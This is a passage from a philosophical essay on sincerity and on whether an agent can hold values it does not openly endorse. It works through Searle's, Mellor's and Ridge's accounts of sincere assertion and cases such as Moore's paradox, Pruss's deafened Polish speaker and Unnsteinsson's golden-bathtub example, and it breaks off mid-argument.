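# Whether an agent can sincerely hold values it does not openly endorse

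## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

Sincerity, as philosophers usually use the word, is a match between what a person expresses and what is in that person's mind. Most of the literature on it concerns speech: what separates an honest statement from a lie, or a real promise from an empty one. A more scattered literature, in moral psychology and the philosophy of mind, concerns the values people live by and what makes those values their own. The question of whether an agent can sincerely hold values it does not openly endorse draws on both. ("Agent" means anything that acts on aims. In nearly all of this literature it means a human being.)

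An agent that does not openly endorse a value may endorse it privately, or may not endorse it at all, either because it has never noticed the value or because it has thought the value over and turned against it. The question therefore has three readings, in which the value is hidden, unrecognised or rejected.

A hidden value is one that the agent privately approves of but conceals. For example, a woman who thinks eating meat is wrong might leave the lamb on her plate at lunch with her in-laws and say nothing about her view. She clearly holds the value, so on this reading an agent can sincerely hold values it does not openly endorse.

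The other two readings are harder. An unrecognised value is one that an agent acts on without having identified it. A man drives four hours whenever his brother is in trouble and has turned down two jobs abroad, but he has never connected these facts or thought of himself as attached to his family. A rejected value is one that an agent acts on but disowns on reflection. A father believes that a child's marks have no bearing on how much affection the child deserves, but he is reliably warmer on days when the marks are good. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a more serious case, a person who sincerely avows the intellectual equality of the races but often acts and reacts as if it were false. An agent's conduct can also be better than the principle it violates. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a slave escape while believing that he is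 doing wrong.

An agent can also state a value it does not hold. A manager tells every new recruit that she values candour, then shuns the first one who criticises her plans. Stated values are those an agent declares in public or in answer to a question, and held values are those that are the agent's own. Candour is one of the manager's stated values but not one of her held values. She may know this, or she may believe what she says. Either way, something she does not state, perhaps a liking for deference, guides how she treats her staff.

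### Sincere speech and sincere holding

"Sincerely" normally describes speech, which is sincere when the words match the speaker's mind. In this question it describes how an agent holds a value, and it means that the value is really the agent's own and not a pose.

A person can sincerely hold a value without speaking sincerely about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are morally wrong but keeps that opinion private. Suppose an official asks about the purges and the Muscovite praises them. The praise is insincere, but the Muscovite's opposition to the purges may still be sincere. The lie is even some evidence of that opposition, since a person with no objection would have had nothing to conceal. In the converse case, the manager who believes her own talk of candour speaks honestly but does not hold the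 value.

*Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) quotes the critic Lionel Trilling on a related split in European literature. According to Trilling, sincerity in French writing meant telling the truth about oneself, including the shameful parts, both to oneself and to others. The English asked only that people communicate without deceiving or misleading. The French standard adds self-knowledge, but it still doesn't test whether someone sincerely holds a value, because the man who keeps driving to his brother's may sincerely value family loyalty even though he has told himself nothing about it.

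### What makes a speech act sincere

An assertion is a speech act that presents a proposition as true. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion (2007) finds this definition of assertion less informative than it looks, because guesses and conjectures also present their contents as true in some sense, and because it is unclear what "presenting" amounts to. The definition still separates asserting from merely uttering. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is. Likewise, a pupil who recites the school motto voices a value without asserting anything about it.

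The standard account of sincere speech comes from the philosopher John Searle. Each type of speech act expresses a particular state of mind, which Searle calls the act's sincerity condition in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. Assertion expresses belief, so an assertion that *p* is sincere if and only if the speaker believes that *p*. Other speech acts have conditions of the same form. Searle gives the one for thanks in his earlier book *Speech Acts*, in a passage that Eriksson quotes.

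| Speech act | State of mind it expresses | An insincere instance |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting that *p* | Belief that *p* | Saying the train is late while believing it is on time |
| Promising to do something | Intention to do it | Promising to repay a loan with no intention of repaying |
| Requesting that someone do something | Desire that they do it | Begging a guest to stay while hoping they will go |
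| Thanking | Gratitude | Thanking an aunt for a present that aroused none |
| Apologising | Regret | Apologising for a remark one is glad to have made |

For this account to work, speakers must be able to express states that they are not in. Otherwise the aunt's nephew would have expressed nothing, and there would be nothing for his real feelings to conflict with. Eriksson says that a person who says "thanks" expresses gratitude whether or not they feel any, but expresses *their* gratitude only if they feel it. In the weaker sense, speakers express a state, roughly, by giving hearers a reason to think they are in it, and an insincere speaker gives a misleading reason.

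Some speech acts have no sincerity condition. Searle observes that a person who declares war cannot be lying, because the declaration brings about what it announces. A judge who pronounces a defendant guilty can lie, because a verdict also makes a claim about what happened. Official values can involve both a declaration and a claim. When a company's board resolves that honesty is now an official value, the resolution makes it one, so the board isn't lying. Any lie would come later, when someone asserts that the company cares about honesty.

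The best-known evidence that assertion is tied to belief is a puzzle that the English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe it" could easily be true, yet nobody can comfortably assert it. Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the second half clashes with what the first half implies. Searle adds that the oddity disappears in the third person, as in "He stated that *p* but didn't really believe that *p*". This is decent evidence that asserting a proposition commits the speaker to it. It is weaker evidence that belief is the state required, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* notes, "It is raining but I have no evidence that it is raining" sounds about as bad and does not mention belief. Philosophers have also produced counterexamples in which speakers are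 wrong about their own minds. Searle's condition is still the orthodox one, and its rivals mostly start as amendments to it.

An avowal is a first-person declaration of what one believes, wants or values, such as "I value thrift". If the avowal is an assertion about oneself, it is sincere by Searle's condition when the speaker believes that she values thrift. If it expresses the valuing directly, as thanks express gratitude, it is sincere only when she does value thrift. The two readings usually give the same verdict, but they differ when the speaker is mistaken about her own values, as in many of the cases that matter here.

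A statement such as "I value thrift" can also be either a report or a resolution. An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, which Searle retells, shows the difference. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but they serve different purposes. If the detective has written "bacon" and the man in fact bought pork chops, the detective can correct the error by changing the word. The shopper cannot correct his own mistake by editing his list. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective's list has to match the purchases, which in turn have to match the shopper's list. If a spendthrift says "I value thrift" as a report, he is wrong, and honesty requires him to take it back. If he says it as a resolution, he has not yet fulfilled it, and his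 spending needs to change.

### Belief, assent, acceptance and endorsement

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. A belief need not be worth announcing, and the person need not be thinking about it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. When the thought occasionally comes to mind, he has the belief occurrently. The rest of the time, including when he is asleep, he has it dispositionally.

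Assent is a narrower term for the conscious mental state of taking a proposition to be true. It differs from saying yes aloud, which a frightened witness can do without assenting. It also requires more than having a thought in mind. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished entertaining a thought from judging it to be true, and a juror who is still weighing the charge has only entertained it so far.

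Acceptance is treating a proposition as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A scientist may build a research programme on a theory that she doubts is literally true. Someone can also believe a proposition without accepting it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone believes that a ladder is stable but, because so much depends on it, does not accept that it is until they have checked. People can accept values too. A civil servant may apply a minister's priorities and explain them to the public without caring about them. This kind of acceptance probably explains many stated values that nobody holds, and it need not involve deceit if everyone understands that the civil servant speaks for the office.

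To endorse a belief, motive or value is to approve of it, on reflection, as one's own. Endorsement differs from assent because a person can recognise a motive without approving of it. For example, someone may assent to the proposition "I am driven by ambition" but thoroughly dislike the ambition. The rejected reading depends on this distinction between recognising a value and endorsing it.

### Belief as a guide to action and as a readiness to judge

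Searle's condition for assertion relies on the notion of belief, and philosophers disagree about what belief is. Many are functionalists, who define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes effects on action and speech in its list of belief's typical effects. Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe will avoid it if they want to stay alive, and will say it is unsafe if asked in conditions that favour a sincere answer. People ordinarily do both, so we have to decide which effect matters more only when someone does one without the other.

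Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) report in *Belief* that philosophers commonly take beliefs to be unified by their role in producing intentional action. This fits well with representationalism, the view that a belief is a representation stored in the mind and available for use. In the encyclopedia's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and does not think about it for days. Kai then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs and tells a ten-year-old daughter. The representation was stored throughout. If such representations can guide conduct without ever coming to mind, then unrecognised beliefs are not very strange, and unrecognised values start to seem less strange too.

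The alternative, dispositionalism, holds that a person believes something if they are disposed to judge, speak and react in the right ways. Its critics Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe it as the view that there is nothing more to believing than having these dispositions. The encyclopedia illustrates its appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan. If he files on time and advises his clients correctly, it seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due on April 15, whatever is inside his head.

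Older versions of the view had difficulties because they relied on outward behaviour. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they would rather stay dry, and the silent Muscovite shows no outward disapproval. Later dispositionalists therefore added private dispositions, such as those to say certain things in inner speech or to feel disapproval. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts felt and cognitive dispositions alongside behavioural ones. Declan Smithies goes further and leaves out behaviour. On his view, to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced.

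Most dispositionalists count conduct, as well as speech and judgement, towards what a person believes. Their accounts differ in how much weight they give conduct when it conflicts with what the person is ready to judge and say. The man who avows racial equality but acts otherwise seems not to believe what he says if belief is whatever guides action, though he does believe it if belief is a readiness to feel convinced. Schwitzgebel holds that the man's judgement in the moment has diverged from his standing belief, which is in an in-between state. Whether the man meets Searle's condition for sincerity therefore depends on which account of belief is used. On the action-guiding account, his avowal is insincere even though he is not trying to deceive anyone.

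## Is insincerity saying what one does not assent to?

Searle's condition can count people as insincere when they mean what they say, and some philosophers conclude that he tied sincerity to the wrong state of mind. Speakers can report only what they think is in their minds, so perhaps sincerity depends on what they believe about their own beliefs. D. H. Mellor defended a view of this kind in "Conscious Belief" (1978). On his account, speakers are sincere if they assent to what they say and insincere if they do not.

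### Speakers who misread their own minds

Eriksson tests Searle's condition on two people who are wrong about their own tastes. One of them, Michael, believes he likes cherries, but he doesn't. When someone asks about his preferences, he answers "Cherries, yummy", meaning to inform them. His words express a liking he does not have, so he fails Searle's condition, even though he is presenting himself as he thinks he is.

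Sara likes vanilla ice-cream but believes that she dislikes it. She plans to stop ice-cream production, and must first get past factory guards who admit only true enthusiasts. When they ask whether she likes vanilla, she says "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy". Her words express a liking she has, so she is sincere by Searle's condition, even though she believes she is deceiving the guards. If we trust our first reactions to the cases, being in the state one's words express is neither necessary for sincerity, as in Michael's case, nor sufficient for it, as in Sara's.

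"Cherries, yummy" expresses a liking, whereas "I like cherries" is Michael's assertion about himself. Searle judges the sincerity of an assertion only by whether the speaker believes it. Michael believes that he likes cherries, and Sara does not believe that she likes vanilla. If they had made assertions instead of saying "yummy", Michael would therefore be sincere and Sara insincere on Searle's account, which is the intuitive result. To challenge his treatment of assertion, a critic needs speakers who are wrong about what they believe.

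A jealous husband may believe that he trusts his wife and, when a friend asks, say that she is faithful. But he goes through her coat pockets and rings her hotel twice a night when she travels. If his conduct is the better guide to his beliefs, he does not believe what he told the friend, so he is insincere by Searle's condition even though he is not trying to fool anyone. Eriksson mentions a similar speaker, who says without hesitation, and without trying to fool his listener, that his girlfriend is not having an affair, although he may know that she is.

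Searle's defenders can accept these verdicts. They may say that Michael has behaved well but still spoken insincerely, because people can be insincere by accident. They may also say that Sara is disingenuous but sincere, because her words accurately show what is in her mind and people often mislead each other while speaking sincerely. Eriksson reports these replies and thinks that intuitions about the cases vary too much to settle the matter.

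Another of his examples makes the reply about Sara harder to accept. Jane wrongly thinks that Bush is still the American president. Hoping to deceive John, she tells him that Obama is, which is true. Nobody would call Jane honest just because her words happened to match the world. Sara's words only happened to match her mind, and it is hard to see why that should make her sincere. A defender of Searle can answer that a lucky match is enough for sincerity, just as a lucky guess can be true. This answer is consistent, but it gives up most of the connection between being sincere and being honest.

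### Assent as a belief about one's own beliefs

Something must change when a long-unnoticed belief comes to mind and the person assents to it. Mellor proposes that the person now believes that they believe it. On this view, assenting to a proposition is having this second-order belief, meaning a belief about one's own beliefs. Sincere assertion, in a line Eriksson quotes, "is saying what one assents to, that is what one believes one believes".

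That line combines the claim that sincere speakers assent to what they say with a theory of what assent consists of. The theory could be false even if the claim is true.

The argument for Mellor's condition depends on what it takes to tell somebody something sincerely. To make it easier to follow, let B*p* mean that the speaker believes *p*, BB*p* that the speaker believes that they believe *p*, and A*p* that the speaker assents to *p*.

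1. Assenting to *p* is believing that one believes it, so A*p* amounts to BB*p*.
2. A speaker who tries to tell a hearer that *p* tries to get the hearer to think that B*p*, and usually to accept *p* on the strength of it.
3. A speaker who tries this sincerely is not trying to give the hearer a belief that the speaker thinks false. So the speaker must think that B*p* is true, which is to say BB*p*.
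4. By step 1, then, A*p*. Anyone who sincerely tells someone that *p* assents to *p*.

This argument requires only that the speaker think B*p* is true, not that it be true. The jealous husband can therefore be sincere when he says that his wife is faithful, because he believes that he believes it, even if his evenings on the telephone suggest that he does not believe it.

The second step is probably the weakest. The philosopher David Owens, whom Eriksson discusses, denies that people who trust an assertion learn the fact through the speaker's belief. A traveller who hears that the bridge is closed turns back without thinking about what the informant believes. If Owens is right, an informant might aim only to get the traveller to believe that the bridge is closed, and step 3 would lack the premise it needs.

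Other assertions seem not to aim at informing anyone. Richard Moran describes a student who repeats in an exam what the lectures said about the causes of the American Civil War, although the lectures did not convince him. Moran thinks the student makes insincere assertions without aiming to misinform the teacher about what he believes. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity hardly arises in an exam. Accusing this student of insincerity would be strange, and so would praising a convinced classmate for speaking sincerely. This reply helps Mellor because it limits the question to occasions when people are actually telling each other things.

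The derivation does not cover every case, though. Eriksson also imagines an innocent suspect facing crooked police officers who are sure of his guilt. The suspect says "I'm innocent" knowing that he cannot convince them, so he can't be intending to inform them, and yet he seems sincere. Mellor's condition still gives the right answer, since the suspect believes that he believes he is innocent, so the condition seems more secure than the argument for it.

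The derivation also shows only that sincere telling requires assent, not that assent is enough. One of Eriksson's speakers believes that it is raining and says so, counting on her listener to distrust her and conclude that it is dry. She assents to what she says but says it to deceive. A supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reverse case, in which a speaker asserts a falsehood from which the hearer will infer the truth. The supplement counts this speaker as sincere and concludes that sincerity cannot require believing what one says.

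It may be better to say that these speakers differ from ordinary ones in a second respect. Unnsteinsson's *Authentic Speech and Insincerity* (2023) separates sincerity, which requires believing *p*, from genuineness, which requires wanting the hearer to believe *p*. The woman who reports the rain to a distrustful listener is sincere but not genuine. The speaker who asserts the helpful falsehood is neither, however kind the intention. Given this distinction, Mellor's condition need not explain by itself everything that is wrong with deceptive speech.

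### Why "p, but I don't believe p" sounds absurd

Mellor's account also offers an explanation of Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "*p*, but I don't believe *p*". Suppose that Searle's condition is right, and that anyone who believes a conjunction believes each half of it. Then a woman who sincerely asserts the sentence believes *p* and also believes that she does not believe *p*. She makes the same sort of mistake about her own mind that Sara makes about vanilla. So Searle's condition allows a speaker in Sara's position to utter Moore's sentence with complete sincerity. To explain why the sentence is absurd, Searle has to add Moore's point about what assertions imply.

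On Mellor's condition, she has to believe that she believes each half. She must believe that she believes *p* (BB*p*), and also believe that she believes that she does not believe *p* (BB(not B*p*)). She would then be attributing to herself a belief about her own mind that she takes to be false. People rarely stay in that position, because they normally give up a belief once they recognise that it is false. A speaker in Sara's position cannot sincerely utter the sentence, since she does not assent to its first half.

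Moore's own example was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did", which could well be true of someone who has forgotten the visit. John N. Williams observes that silently believing such a thing is as absurd as saying it, so an explanation that mentions only speech would leave half of the puzzle unexplained. Mellor's account can extend to the silent case, because assent does not require an audience. Anyone who thinks the sentence through with conviction faces the same difficulty as someone who says it aloud. However, the account covers only conscious belief. It implies that a man who believes that his father despised him, and who also believes that he believes no such thing, is merely mistaken about himself, which seems right.

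### Speakers who mistake what their words express

People can be wrong about what their words express as well as about their own minds. In another of Eriksson's examples, Elvis thinks that "Sorry" expresses shame, when it conventionally expresses regret. He realises that he has offended Priscilla, feels ashamed but not at all regretful, and says "Sorry". He does not feel what the word expresses, nor does he believe that he does, so a simple extension of Mellor's condition to apologies would make him insincere too, even though he has done his best to tell Priscilla how he feels.

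In *Sincerity and Expressivism*, Ridge (2006) proposes a condition that deals with both kinds of mistake and applies to every type of speech act. A speech act is sincere exactly when the speaker believes she is in the state of mind that she takes the act to express. The condition therefore depends on two beliefs, one about the speaker's mind and one about her language. Elvis meets it because he believes that he feels shame and that "Sorry" expresses it. An applicant who believes she values efficiency and thinks "officious" means "efficient" also meets it when she tells an interviewer "I value officiousness".

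Ridge also distinguishes insincerity from mere non-sincerity, a difference he thinks philosophers often neglect. The distinction is useful for describing people who have no view about their own minds. Someone who has recited a creed since childhood may never have formed a belief about whether she believes it. By Ridge's condition she is not sincere, but "insincere" seems too harsh a word for her. One natural option is to reserve "insincere" for speakers who think they lack the state they are expressing.

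The "expressivism" of the title is a family of theories about moral language. Expressivists hold that a moral statement such as "Cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude like disapproval, while others think it states a belief about moral facts. If expressivists are right, "Cruelty is wrong" works much as "Cherries, yummy" does, and the choice between Searle and Ridge makes a large difference. Searle's condition requires a person who sincerely says that cruelty is wrong to disapprove of cruelty. Ridge's requires only that the person believe that they disapprove of it and that their words express this disapproval. Under Ridge's condition, sincere moral talk would be good evidence of the values speakers think they have, but evidence of their actual values only as far as they know themselves.

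For assertions, the accounts compare as follows. The column for Ridge assumes that the speaker knows that assertions express belief.

| Believes *p*? | Believes that they believe *p*? | Example | Searle | Mellor | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Someone who sees the rain and reports it | Sincere | Sincere | Sincere |
| No | Yes | The jealous husband who says that his wife is faithful | Insincere | Sincere | Sincere |
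| Yes | No | An unwitting believer who asserts *p* in order to deceive | Sincere | Insincere | Insincere |
| No | No | An ordinary liar | Insincere | Insincere | Insincere |

How many real people belong in the two middle rows depends on what belief is. On Declan Smithies's view, the jealous husband's conviction that his wife is faithful is enough for belief, so he moves to the top row, where nobody disagrees about his case. If belief is whatever guides action, many people may belong in the middle rows. Someone who accepts a view like Smithies's therefore has less reason to abandon Searle's condition.

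### What else listeners expect of a sincere speaker

Ridge's condition counts some misleading speakers as sincere. Eriksson gives an example from Bernard Williams, in which St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors came towards him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away", and rowed on. He believed what he said and knew that he believed it. But he must have known that his pursuers would conclude that he did not know where Athanasius was.

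Eriksson raises a different worry about promises. In Eriksson's example, David has been unfaithful to his wife many times and has promised each time to stop. Each time, he believes he has the intention he expresses, so by Ridge's condition each promise is sincere. But by now David ought to know better. Eriksson thinks the promise would have a better claim to be sincere if David had just come back from treatment, because his confidence would be more reasonable.

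To accommodate such speakers, Eriksson describes a more demanding kind of sincerity, which he calls a communicative virtue. The speaker must satisfy Ridge's condition and want the hearer to believe, on the basis of what she says, that she is in the state she thinks she is expressing. She must not want the hearer to attribute to her any state she thinks she lacks, which rules out Athanasius. She must also have adequate justification for expressing the state, which rules out David before his treatment. How much justification is adequate may depend on the occasion and on who is relying on her.

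The justification requirement matters a good deal for stated values. The manager who praises candour and shuns her critics may honestly believe that she values candour. If so, Mellor and Ridge would not count her as insincere. But if she has driven away one critic after another, she has had David's kind of evidence about herself. On Eriksson's account, she would then be at fault even if she is not lying.

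Eriksson does not claim that this is what sincerity really is. He compares the word "sincerity" with "meaning", which can refer to what a word means or to what a speaker means by it. Philosophers of language want to know whether the speaker is in the state the words express, and Searle's condition serves them well. People who praise and blame each other for sincerity care more about whether the speaker tried to get things right, so they need something closer to Ridge's condition. This difference explains why people disagree about Michael and Sara. The explanation is a little too convenient, though, because a philosopher who allows enough senses of a word can answer any counterexample by assigning it to another sense. A single condition that handled all the cases would be preferable.

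### Speakers who assent to nothing of the kind

Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, argue that no one has yet offered such a condition. They accept that there are persuasive counterexamples to the simple view that speakers are insincere when they do not believe what they assert. They then consider four replacements, which respectively define an insincere speaker as one who does not express a belief in *p*, does not believe that they believe *p*, does not assent to *p*, or expresses none of these states. They contend that all four also face counterexamples. They treat second-order belief and assent as separate candidates, although Mellor thought they were the same.

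Even so, *How to Express Implicit Attitudes* (Unnsteinsson 2023) describes the requirement that sincere speakers believe what they assert as close to a consensus in work on sincerity and lying. But some speakers seem sincere without believing, or assenting to, what they assert. *Sincerely Asserting What You Do Not Believe* (Pruss 2012) describes a speaker of English and Polish who loses his hearing in an earthquake. Nobody reacts when he talks, because they are busy with people in a worse state, and he concludes that he has lost his voice too. He then sees a sign asking for Polish speakers to help the rescuers, goes up to an organiser who cannot lip-read, and tries to say in English, "I can presently speak out loud in Polish". To his surprise, he succeeds.

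When the man made the attempt, he believed that the sentence was false. He did not believe that he believed it, and he did not assent to it. But he knew that it would be true if he managed to say it, and that if he failed he would not have told anyone anything. Pruss argues that the man did not compromise his integrity at all, and that an insincere assertion always does so to some degree, so this assertion must be sincere. Pruss also argues that the man was not only testing his voice. If he had said "Mandarin" instead of "Polish", knowing that he speaks no Mandarin, he would have broken a rule of assertion, so he must have been asserting something.

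A second case of Pruss's has the same structure. A man has programmed a robot to bring him a drink whenever he says a certain long sentence, which includes a prediction that the robot will do so. He tries to say the sentence to Jones, who always interrupts, so he expects to be cut short. But Jones happens to be curious about the robot and lets him finish. The prediction comes true because he made it, though he didn't believe it when he began.

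A referee suggested to Pruss that a sincere speaker must either believe the assertion or believe that it will be true if it succeeds. Pruss points out that this is too generous, because the deafened man would meet the requirement whether he said that he could speak Polish aloud or that he could not. The two statements can hardly both be sincere when his beliefs contain no contradiction. Pruss suggests instead that sincerity might consist in believing that one will be asserting a truth if the assertion succeeds, though he doubts whether small children have such complicated beliefs.

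These cases are good evidence that sincerity does not strictly require assent. They are weak evidence about what people say about their values, because they all depend on sentences that the act of speaking makes true, such as "I can speak". Saying "I value thrift" does not make the speaker value thrift.

### Can assent come apart from second-order belief?

Cases in which someone assents without having the second-order belief, or has the belief without assenting, are more damaging to Mellor because they concern ordinary assertions. If such cases are possible, his theory of assent is wrong, and we have to ask whether sincerity depends on assent or on second-order belief.

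One difference is that Harry presumably believes he finds plaid ties hideous even while he is asleep, when he is not assenting to anything. Mellor could answer this objection by counting only second-order beliefs that are currently active in the person's thinking.

That repair does not help with people who learn about their beliefs from someone else. Suppose a psychoanalyst persuades a patient that he believes his brother cheated him of an inheritance. The evidence is convincing, since the patient forgets his brother's birthdays and loses his temper when anyone mentions wills. The patient now consciously believes that he has this belief. But when he considers the inheritance itself, he finds no reason to think anything improper happened. He has the second-order belief but does not assent to the claim that his brother cheated him. Richard Moran objects more generally that second-order belief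 is too broad a notion to capture what is distinctive about conscious belief.

If this patient announces "My brother cheated me", he does not seem sincere. He can sincerely say "It turns out I believe that my brother cheated me", which is an assertion about himself. Mellor's condition fails to distinguish the two statements, because it makes the sincerity of the statement about the brother depend on what the patient believes about his own mind. A condition requiring conscious assent does distinguish them.

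People can also assent without the second-order belief. In John Turri's example, which Pruss discusses, Ellie is an eliminativist, meaning she thinks beliefs do not exist. She is convinced that eliminativism is true, and she says so. She also says that she does not believe it, since on her view nobody believes anything. If she is wrong about eliminativism, then she does believe it, but she does not believe that she does. By Mellor's condition, every assertion she makes is insincere, whatever its subject.

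Pruss is not fully persuaded that Ellie's case answers Moore, because eliminativism may be an absurd position. Even if it is, that does not help Mellor, since people can sincerely assert absurd things. A better defence of Mellor would be that Ellie's official theory is wrong about her. She plans her day around what she thinks and corrects people who misreport her opinions, so perhaps she does believe that she has beliefs, even though she denies it in seminars. Mellor could then call her directions to the station sincere. But he would have to say that when she denies having beliefs, the view she professes differs from the one she acts on, and this is at least open to dispute.

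Pruss has a shorter example that involves no strange doctrine. An expert who knows both the speaker and the subject tells the speaker, "*Q*, and you don't believe that *Q*", and invites him to work out the consequences. The speaker, who is a little slow, repeats the whole claim about himself and then infers "*Q*". For a moment, before he notices that he has come to believe *Q*, he has inferred and asserted it while still thinking that he does not believe it. Pruss uses the case against Moore and adds that a distraction could prolong the moment indefinitely. The case also counts against Mellor, because the speaker takes *Q* to be true and says so in good faith before he believes that he believes it.

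Children may be the most common example. Pruss notes that small children seem able to assert things sincerely before they can form complex beliefs about their own minds. A two-year-old who says "Doggy gone" appears to mean it. Eriksson considers the same objection to Ridge's condition and is undecided. He finds it hard to see very young children as truthful or deceitful in the relevant sense, partly because they lack an adequate conception of other minds. On that view, the child's remark would be neither sincere nor insincere, which fits Ridge's category of mere non-sincerity. This position is tenable, but it puts the child's plain statement about the dog in the same category as a half-attentive recital of a creed.

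Adults often speak without consulting their opinions either. Bernard Williams, as Eriksson reports, held that sincerity at its most basic is openness, a lack of inhibition, and that spontaneous assertion does not usually involve finding out what one believes. For example, someone asked whether there is milk may answer without first considering what they believe. Spontaneous remarks do not always express beliefs, because people blurt out things that they immediately correct. But if Williams is right about how people come to make such remarks, Mellor needs to credit them with many second-order beliefs that play no visible part in what they say.

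In *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, Marcus and Schwenkler set out the natural thought that, since a belief is a psychological state, people must learn about their own beliefs by observing or detecting them. If so, detection can fail, and people can assent to things without registering that they believe them. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested that I can instead find out whether I believe there will be a third world war by considering whether there will be one. If I conclude that there will, I can say that I believe it. On this view, I assent first and then form the belief about myself.

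More recent work also starts from assent. Nico Silins argues that consciously judging something to be true justifies people in attributing the belief to themselves. Daniel Gregory rejects Silins's argument for this but defends a related claim, that sincerely asserting a proposition, aloud or silently, justifies the self-attribution. He also holds that there is something it is like to make a sincere assertion. Both use the conscious act to support the second-order belief. If the act were just having that belief, as Mellor's theory of assent implies, the belief would be supporting itself.

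Together, these cases are a fairly strong argument against identifying assent with second-order belief. They are a much weaker argument against the idea that sincere speakers assent to what they say, provided that assent means consciously taking the proposition to be true. On that definition, Ellie and the child with the dog are sincere, the jealous husband is still sincere, and the patient who accuses his brother is not. Andreas Stokke gives a similar account, on which insincere speech communicates something that does not correspond to the speaker's conscious attitudes. The deafened Polish speaker remains an exception, and Athanasius shows that a speaker can mislead people while assenting to every word.

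A person can be in much the same position as the patient with regard to his own values. The man who drives four hours whenever his brother is in trouble might look over his record and conclude that he values family loyalty. If he says "I value family loyalty", he sincerely assents to a claim about himself, on good evidence. He might still be unable to say sincerely that family loyalty is good, because on reflection he is not convinced that it is.

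## When conscious and unconscious attitudes conflict, which one makes speech sincere?

Suppose the man with the troubled brother has never reviewed his own conduct. A colleague asks about his family, and he says, without meaning to mislead, that relatives don't matter much to him. He is consciously indifferent, but his long drives suggest an attachment he has not recognised. That attachment is an implicit attitude, which influences his conduct although he would not ascribe it to himself. He has spoken sincerely if sincerity depends on conscious attitudes, but not if it depends on implicit ones.

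### The case for conscious attitudes

Stokke argues in *Lying and Insincerity* (2018), as he had in a 2014 article, that conscious attitudes determine whether speech is sincere. On his account, speakers are insincere exactly when something they communicate does not match their conscious attitudes.

People can communicate more than they say. When Athanasius told his pursuers that the traitor was not far away, he said something he believed, but he also communicated that he was not the traitor. Stokke can therefore count him as insincere without calling him a liar. One sign of the difference is that speakers can withdraw what they only imply. Someone who answers an invitation to Paul's party with "I have to work" can add "but I might come anyway" without contradicting themselves. The account also covers questions and commands. Stokke thinks only declarative sentences can be lies, but someone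 who asks after a neighbour's mother without caring about the answer can still be insincere.

One reason to judge sincerity by conscious attitudes rather than deeper ones is that people cannot easily answer for the deeper ones. Calling someone insincere is usually an accusation, and speakers have no direct access to their buried beliefs or ultimate motives, though they do know what they consciously thought when they spoke.

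Stokke's discussion of lying suggests another reason. He imagines a politician, Tony, who has concluded from intelligence reports that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction but tells the public that it does. After the war that follows, the reports turn out to have been wrong, and Iraq did have the weapons. Stokke thinks Tony clearly lied, even though what he said was true. Eriksson thinks a lie has to be false, so he would say Tony only tried to lie, but he would still call him insincere. As with Jane and Sara, a deceiver does not seem to become sincere just because their words happen to match the facts or an attitude they haven't noticed in themselves.

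The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks, because people can also be responsible for what they fail to notice. We blame a driver who did not see the cyclist, and we might blame the manager who has never noticed that she shuns her critics. Stokke could reply that carelessness about oneself is a different fault from insincerity. That seems right, but he would then need another reason to say that insincerity must be conscious, since people can be responsible for both faults.

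### The golden bathtub

Unnsteinsson argues, against Stokke and others, that when a speaker's conscious and implicit attitudes conflict, the implicit one is at least as good a candidate for determining what the speaker means, and probably a better one. He then extends this conclusion to sincerity. He tries to derive the same result from two rival theories of meaning instead of relying on readers' intuitions about cases. Climate scientists similarly put more trust in a prediction when several incompatible models produce it.

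In his main example, a personal assistant has the job of buying a birthday present for a friend called Peg. The assistant's employer says, "A golden bathtub would be nice." She could be asserting that Peg ought to have a golden bathtub. She could also be merely suggesting it, which conveys only that there is some reason to think Peg ought to have one, but not enough to settle the matter.

In fact the employer is convinced that Peg should have the bathtub and does not take any other idea seriously. But golden bathtubs are expensive and frivolous, and she would be ashamed to admit to believing this, even privately. She therefore thinks of her remark as a mere suggestion and is consciously only speculating, although she implicitly believes Peg should have the bathtub. Unnsteinsson thinks she may have chosen the sentence partly because it is ambiguous, which helps her mislead herself as well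 as others.

Unnsteinsson compares this with evidence that professionals lower their voices, apparently without realising it, when they give expert advice but not when they give directions. The comparison makes it more plausible that people manage impressions unconsciously, but it is weaker evidence that they hold hidden beliefs as definite as the employer's. He also admits that the voice findings have other interpretations.

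Unnsteinsson first considers intentionalism, the theory that what speakers mean depends on the effect they intend to have on a hearer's mind. The employer thinks she intends only for the assistant to consider a bathtub. But because she is in fact convinced that Peg should have the bathtub, Unnsteinsson finds it plausible that she also has a hidden intention to communicate that conviction. His evidence is that the assistant would misunderstand her if he came back with a gold chaise longue, which would have been a reasonable response to a suggestion. So she means that Peg should have the bathtub. Intentionalists can agree with Searle that a speaker is sincere only if she has the attitude she communicates. The employer has that attitude, but only implicitly.

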